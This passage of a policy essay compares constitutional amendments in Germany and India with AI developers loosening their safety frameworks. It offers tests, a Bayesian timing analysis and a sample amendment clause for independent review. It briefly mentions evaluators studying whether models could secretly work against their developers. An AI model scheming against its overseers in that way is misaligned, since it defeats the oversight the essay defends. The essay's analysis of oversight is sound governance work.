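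The parts of the amendment have to be judged separately. The defence exemption had a strong new reason, and the parties made the change openly, so voters knew whom to blame. The case for the fund was less urgent, and the investment quota is the most evasive part, because the government can satisfy it while defeating its purpose. The court did not endorse any of this by refusing to stop the vote, since its job was to decide whether the old parliament had the power to act.

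India provides a clearer example of an evasive amendment. In June 1975 a court found the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament. In August, with many of her opponents in prison under a state of emergency, parliament amended the constitution so that courts could not review her election. Parliament followed the amendment procedure, but the change protected one person from a rule that a court had already found she had broken. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment in November, ruling that parliament cannot amend certain features of the constitution.

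### Rules that no majority may change

Germany lists such features in Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters remembered 1933, when the Nazis arrested or intimidated many of their opponents and then obtained a two-thirds majority for a law that let the government legislate without parliament.

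The article does not say that it protects itself, so a literal reader might conclude that legislators could repeal it first and then abolish elections. Most German lawyers think it does protect itself, for the same reason that the New South Wales law had to cover its own repeal. But Article 146 leaves open the possibility that the German people will freely adopt a new constitution.

The list in Article 79(3) does not include a borrowing limit of 0.35 per cent, so opponents of the 2025 amendment have to connect the limit with something that is on the list. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Sondervermögen* reports that nearly two dozen former FDP members of the Bundestag filed a complaint against the amendment in March 2026, calling it a de facto abolition of the debt brake. They argue that it restricts parliament's control of the budget and shifts today's costs into the future.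 The argument has some basis, because the court has treated control of the budget as part of democracy in earlier cases. But the court has read Article 79(3) narrowly, and annulled no amendment under it in the article's first 75 years.

India's constitution does not list provisions that parliament cannot amend, and its judges supplied the limit. In *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled seven to six that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". The judges in the majority gave different examples of that structure, including democracy, federalism and the separation of powers. Parliament responded in 1976 with an amendment stating that its power to amend had no limits. The court struck that amendment down in 1980, reasoning that parliament cannot use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one.

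The democratic objection is that unelected judges can overrule even an almost unanimous parliament, leaving voters no ordinary way to correct them. This objection is stronger against India's doctrine than against Germany's list, because India's judges decide what the doctrine includes and nobody can read it in advance. In 2015 the Indian court struck down an amendment that would have given politicians and outside members a role in choosing senior judges. Parliament had passed it almost unanimously, and more than half of the states had ratified it. The court held that judicial independence was part of the basic structure. It may have been right, but it was also protecting the judges' power over appointments.

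Defenders of unamendable rules reply that a majority can correct most bad amendments later, but may lose the chance if an amendment abolishes free elections or puts the government above the courts. This argument justifies a short list of rules that keep later correction possible. It gives little support for adding the debt brake to that list, because Germans who think their government borrows too much can still vote for a different one.

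## Tests and safeguards drawn from the cases

Voters can replace a government that loosens its own rules, but they cannot replace the directors of an AI company. They need some other way to tell whether a change was fair, and some way to stop it if it was not. Seven questions help with the first task:

- Route: did the party follow a procedure that it had fixed beforehand?
- Knowledge: did the people deciding know that the rule was about to bind them?
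- Gain: who benefited from the change?
- Consent: did anyone outside the bound party have to agree?
- Purpose: did the rule's purpose have equal protection afterwards?
- Reliance: did the change spare people who had already relied on the rule?
- Publication: did the party publish its reasons and the old text before the change took effect?

| Case | Route | Knowledge | Gain | Consent | Purpose | Reliance | Publication |
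|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray software retrained under an agreed plan (invented) | Yes | No | Maker and patients | Regulator | Yes | Yes | Criteria agreed first |
| New outcome in the remdesivir trial | Yes | Apparently not | Nobody could tell | Required by law | Probably | Does not arise | Two weeks late |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, 2025 | Yes | Probably | Company | No | Nearly, it argued | No | By the day it applied |
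| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | Yes | Thought it likely | Company | No | No | No | Same day |
| OpenAI narrows its misalignment safeguards, 2026 | No | Yes | Company | No | Doubtful | No | With the launch |
| OpenAI restructures, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Company and investors | Two attorneys general | Partly | Partly | In outline |
| San Onofre's new steam generators | Yes | Yes | Operator, it expected | For some parts | No | Does not arise | No |
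| Gateway rents out customers' data | Ignored | Yes | Company | Required, not sought | No | No | No |
| Germany moves €60 billion, 2022 | Exception misused | Yes | Coalition | No | No | Does not arise | Backdated |
| Germany amends its debt brake, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Incoming coalition | Greens and state chamber | Partly | No | Yes, in haste |
| India shields its prime minister, 1975 | Yes | Yes | Prime minister | Many opponents in prison | No | No | As a bill |

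Several of these entries are judgements that the parties would dispute, especially in the column on purpose.

### Which answers carry the most weight

The question about purpose matters most because it concerns the people the rule is for. Even if the X-ray company retrained its software only to make money, patients with collapsed lungs are no worse off, since the software still finds at least 92 per cent of them. Edison probably believed its new steam generators were safe, but that belief did not protect the tubes. Outsiders often lack the information to answer the question about purpose, and the party that wants the change has an interest in the answer.

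Outside consent is valuable mainly because it gives the judgement about purpose to someone with less to gain. It is worth little if the person consenting depends on the party or sees only what the party chooses to show.

Ignorance of whom a change will help is strong evidence of good faith, as in the remdesivir trial. Knowledge does not show bad faith, because most people who change a rule know that it is about to bind them, which is usually when they notice its faults. A "yes" in the knowledge column therefore means only that the party owes outsiders more proof.

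A party with a good reason for changing a rule loses little by publishing the change, for example by listing a weakened threshold in its changelog. Failing to publish is therefore more revealing than such a small omission might seem. People's reliance on the old rule mostly affects what the party owes them afterwards. A company can be right to change a rule and still owe something to an engineer who joined because of it.

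Whether a party followed its own procedure and whether it stood to benefit are the least useful signs for telling revision from evasion. Eight of the eleven parties, including India's parliament, followed an existing procedure, and nearly all of them stood to benefit. Avoiding the procedure is still grounds for suspicion, as when OpenAI put its narrower reading in a launch document.

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. In the weapons example, suppose that a week before the launch, testers discover that the information covered by their questions for threshold T is available in any university library. The directors raise T that afternoon and publish the change the next morning. They knew the rule was about to constrain them, their company gained, nobody outside the company consented, and customers had no notice. By that count, the change would look like an evasion, even though the model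 gives an attacker nothing new. Two biologists could confirm this at a library within a day.

The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Suppose T is a score of 60 on a test, the developer's best model scores 45, and the company's researchers privately expect next year's model to score 65. In January the company proposes to raise T to 70. It gives six months' notice, publishes both texts, lets existing customers keep the old terms and obtains the consent of an advisory panel that it pays. It can truthfully say that no model is near the threshold. The change meets every formal requirement, but a model that scores 65 will help an amateur build a weapon just as much in July as it would have in January. Only the question about purpose exposes this, and only if somebody outside the company can find out what a model that scores 65 enables a person to do. Germany's investment quota has a similar weakness,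 since the government can meet it while cutting ordinary investment.

### How much suspicious timing proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far timing alone should move an observer. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of evasion after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the change is an evasion ÷ chance of the evidence if it is honest)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that of 1,000 changes that weaken a safety rule, 200 are evasions and 800 are honest. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the evasions and 30 per cent of the honest changes come when the old rule is about to block a launch.

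| What the observer learns | Evasions | Honest changes | Chance of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a rule is weaker | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The old rule was about to block a launch | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| It was, and the company left the change out of its changelog | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| It was, but an independent reviewer found the protection unchanged | 32 | 216 | 13% |

The timing doubles the chance of evasion, but the change is still more likely to be honest than not. The last two rows are based on the assumptions that a company conceals 50% of its evasions and 10% of its honest changes, and that a reviewer clears 90% of honest changes but also 20% of evasions. Evidence of concealment or a reviewer's finding changes the estimate substantially, so looking for either is more useful than arguing about dates.

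The result depends most on how often honest changes come at awkward moments. If only 10 per cent do, the timing raises the chance of evasion to 67 per cent. Repetition also raises the chance. If a developer is either always honest or always evasive, with the same starting odds, then after three weakenings in a row at awkward moments, the chance that it is evasive is about 83 per cent.

An observer also has to compare the change with the right event. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critique of Anthropic on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that each of the company's public warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, though the blogger admits he cannot prove that anyone timed them. For the autumn, he lists new models on 22 September and 9 November, the company's share prospectus on 26 October and its listing on 19 November. Anthropic published essays on 12 September and 30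 November, and 75 of the 80 days in that period fell within two weeks of one of those events, so almost any announcement would have looked well timed. An observer learns much more from finding that an old rule would have blocked a particular launch, because that is true on far fewer days.

### Slow to loosen and quick to tighten

The simplest safeguard is a waiting period. A company publishes the old text, the new text and its reasons, and the weaker rule takes effect some weeks later. Employees, customers and governments can object before then, and the directors cannot weaken a rule the night before a launch.

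The notice period should be longer than the time it usually takes to comply. In the weapons example, engineers need two months to repair the filter. With 30 days' notice, raising the threshold T is the faster way to launch, so the company still has a reason to raise it. With 90 days' notice, repairing the filter is a month faster. If a repair would take a year, no reasonable notice period would be long enough, so the company also needs a rule that a new threshold does not apply to models it has already tested.

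A developer can defeat a waiting period by planning ahead. It might announce several weaker rules before it has a model that requires them, then rely on them when it does. Advance notice helps only if someone reads the announcements and has the standing to object.

The main objection is that delay can block urgent repairs. Suppose a framework requires outside experts to spend ten days attacking every new version of the filter before the company installs it. If engineers learn that criminals have found a way round the current version, following the rule would delay the fix by ten days. Clinical researchers solved a similar problem with their exception for immediate hazards. A framework could copy it by letting the company depart from a rule at once to protect the people the rule is for, provided it reports the departure within days. The exception has to exclude lost revenue and the behaviour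 of rivals, since a developer could otherwise describe almost any launch as a response to danger.

A company should also be able to tighten its rules without waiting. One provision of Anthropic's policy encourages this. Williams and Freund point out that it commits the company to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is similar.

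Someone has to decide whether a change tightens or loosens a rule, and many changes do both. In May 2026 Anthropic lowered the amount of damage required to meet its threshold for novel weapons but raised the level of skill required. A workable definition is that a change tightens a rule only if the new text would stop every release that the old text would have stopped. A mixed change fails this test, even if it improves safety overall, and has to go through the slower procedure. This prevents a company from hiding one serious weakening among several small improvements.

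Developers will object that if a company can adopt a strict rule in a day but needs three months and someone else's permission to drop it, cautious lawyers will advise against adopting it. Letting companies introduce rules as trials would partly address this objection. For example, Anthropic could have introduced its 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research as a six-month trial with a published end date. Ending the wait on that date would not have broken a promise.

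### Consent and interpretation outside the company

A waiting period gives people time to object, but the company can still ignore them. Under a consent rule, the company cannot weaken a safeguard unless an outsider, such as a regulator, trustee or technical reviewer, agrees. OpenAI's restructuring shows that this can work even when the officials who must agree have limited information.

When a reviewer who must consent to rule changes fails as a safeguard, the usual reason is that the reviewer depends on the company. If the company pays the reviewer, chooses its replacement and controls what it sees, the reviewer will learn to agree. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed a federal law in June 2026 to address a related problem. Developers would hire independent evaluators, but a system would rate and assign them so that a developer could not shop around for the most lenient. A reviewer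 who can block rule changes has more power than an evaluator, so there is a stronger case for assigning the reviewer rather than letting the company choose.

A more serious objection is that such a reviewer has no mandate either, since nobody elected it. It may also refuse too often, because it will attract far more blame for approving a disaster than for delaying a useful product. A deadline and a duty to publish reasons would help. It would also help to let the company's board adopt a refused change after a year. The reviewer would then have no permanent veto, and the directors could not use the change for a launch they are already planning.

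The stricter the amendment procedure, the more a company gains by reinterpreting its rules instead of amending them. A developer that must give 90 days' notice and win an outside vote to change its rules may instead call next week's release a "preview" to avoid the rules for releases. If nothing controls interpretation, a strict amendment procedure could therefore lead to fewer honest amendments and more dishonest readings, leaving the public worse informed than before. A company that adopts a notice period or an outside vote also needs an independent interpreter.

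Anthropic's research threshold illustrates what an interpreter would do. It is met only if progress is at least twice as fast as each of two earlier or expected rates. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The policy does not settle whether an estimate of 1.9 with that much uncertainty counts as double. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. That affects the answer too, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic had observed without significant help from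 AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic announced its own finding, based on future models, on 10 November. So an outsider with good access applied the company's rule at least as promptly as the company did. But her reading had no formal force, so Anthropic's would have prevailed if the two had disagreed.

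Under a better arrangement, employees and outside assessors could refer disputed questions to the interpreter, and the stricter reading would apply until the interpreter answered. They need this right because a company with a convenient reading has no reason to ask. For example, they might ask what counts as safety research, which is exempt from Anthropic's 14-day wait. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides this.

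Hobbes's warning about crafty interpreters applies to independent ones too, because they can also slowly turn a rule into something its authors never intended. The company should be able to correct this by amending the text, with the usual notice and consent, but not by dismissing the interpreter over an inconvenient answer.

### What the outside assessors of autumn 2026 may do

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei wanted the evaluators to assess whether safety practices were being followed, report incidents and examine models during training.

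Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. An information barrier prevents even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects from seeing the six employees' work.

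The publication terms are fairly strong. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic plans similar terms for evaluators in the middle of its three tiers, who will have less access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

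METR had already criticised Anthropic in public under earlier arrangements. In May 2026, it published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research, and found that the report's analysis there did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and badly framed questions.

Redactions can still remove much of the value of an outside opinion. In METR's November report, which was separate from the new scheme, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, and accepted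 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of the report. Readers did learn of METR's unwelcome judgment that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

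OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and its terms are narrower. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets them out:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six in the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. It can set its own priorities within that run, and a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on its scope.
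- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers then learn more than they would if Apollo said nothing.

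Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching assessors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are worthwhile but fall well short of Altman's pledge. He notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic has not fully delivered employee-like access either, because companies want to protect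 their intellectual property.

Neither company's announced terms give an assessor any say over changes to its safety framework, whether through a vote, a right to see drafts or the power to settle disputes over its meaning. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish. Anthropic's policy also provides for a third party to review each year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments, as Williams and Freund note, but this review happens after the fact.

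Embedded assessors could nevertheless answer two of the seven questions better than anybody else. They can see which test results a company had on the day it proposed a change, so they could report what the directors knew. They may also be able to judge whether a new safeguard protects people as well as the old one. With little effort, the companies could show METR or Apollo every proposed weakening before it takes effect and let them publish an opinion on it. That opinion would not amount to consent, but it would make it riskier for a company to justify the change with a convenient explanation.

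### Exit costs and expiry dates

A reviewer's refusal has more force if ignoring it costs the company money. The deposit suggested earlier, held by an independent trustee, would do this because the company could not cancel it.

The deposit has to exceed what the developer would gain from a breach. If a two-month delay would cost the developer $400 million, it would still save money by launching on time and forfeiting a $100 million deposit or paying California's maximum penalty of $1 million. Even a large deposit may lead directors to see the rule as one they are free to break for a price.

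A flat exit cost also discourages honest corrections as much as evasions. Linking the cost to consent reduces this problem. If an independent reviewer agrees that a change leaves people as safe as before, the company keeps its deposit. It loses the money only if it breaks the rule or changes it over the reviewer's objection. The company's willingness to pay is then no longer needed as evidence that the rule was mistaken, which was the weakness of the flat cost. Small developers will still object that they cannot afford to lock up so much money, so the deposit should probably depend on revenue.

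Expiry dates suit exceptions better than rules. If a waiver lapses after 30 days, the company must justify it again to keep it, so it cannot become permanent by default. OpenAI's rival-release clause would be much safer if each adjustment ended after three months unless OpenAI showed that the rival's system was still available without comparable safeguards. Germany's constitutional court applied the same idea when it held that permission to borrow in an emergency expires at the end of the year.

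Renewals can become routine, particularly if the same people approve them every time. Requiring fuller reasons for each renewal makes this less likely. Companies may object that customers cannot plan around permissions that keep expiring, which is a fair complaint if a permission lasts only a few weeks. A safety rule itself should not expire automatically, because a developer could then wait for the date and launch the next morning without anyone having to decide that the rule was no longer needed. A fixed review date lets the company correct the rule without this risk.

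### A sample amendment clause

A developer could combine these safeguards in a short clause. The periods are illustrative.

1. A change is a weakening if it would allow anything that the old text prevented. The company treats a doubtful case as a weakening. Other changes may take effect at once.
2. To weaken a rule, the company publishes the old text, the new text, its reasons and a list of the models it has already tested against the rule. The change takes effect after 90 days if the Reviewer agrees that it leaves the people whom the rule protects at least as safe.
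3. The old rule continues to govern every model on that list. The Reviewer may lift this restriction and shorten the 90 days if it finds that the old rule caught a model by mistake.
4. If the Reviewer refuses, the board may still adopt the change one year after publication. The Trustee then pays the company's deposit to a public-health charity.
5. The Reviewer decides what the framework means. The company, any employee and any embedded assessor may ask. The stricter reading applies until the Reviewer answers.
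6. The company may depart from a rule at once to remove an immediate danger to the people whom the rule protects. Lost revenue and the conduct of rivals do not qualify. The company tells the Reviewer within two days and the public within five, and the departure ends after 30 days.
7. If the company releases a model in breach of the framework, the Trustee pays out the deposit.
8. This clause also governs changes to itself and the replacement of the Reviewer or the Trustee.

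In the weapons example, the launch is a week away and the filter needs two months of repairs. If the directors want to raise T, they have to wait at least 90 days, and even then the new threshold will not cover this model. The quickest way to launch is therefore to repair the filter.

If the testers discover that the answers to their questions are in any library, the company asks the Reviewer to find that the old rule applied to the model by mistake. The Reviewer sends biologists to check. If they agree within the week, the launch goes ahead on the announced date. If they need longer, somebody else's error briefly delays the company's launch, which is a real drawback of the clause.

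The directors might instead call the event a preview and open it to anyone with a credit card. An engineer who thinks this is a release can ask the Reviewer, and the model stays unreleased until the Reviewer answers. If the experts' method works only through uploaded images, the company can propose to launch with uploads switched off. That is still a weakening, because the old text forbids the launch, but the Reviewer can shorten the wait once tests confirm that no other route through the filter works. To do this, the Reviewer has to read the third item broadly enough to cover a danger the company has removed by other means, and a careful drafter would state explicitly that the item covers such cases.

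The conduct of rivals, including a launch, would not justify an immediate departure by the company. The directors could propose a general exception for such cases and adopt it after a year even if the Reviewer refused, at the cost of the deposit. They could also launch next week in open breach, but the Trustee would then pay out the deposit. The Attorney General could also sue if the company had included the clause in its framework under California's SB 53.
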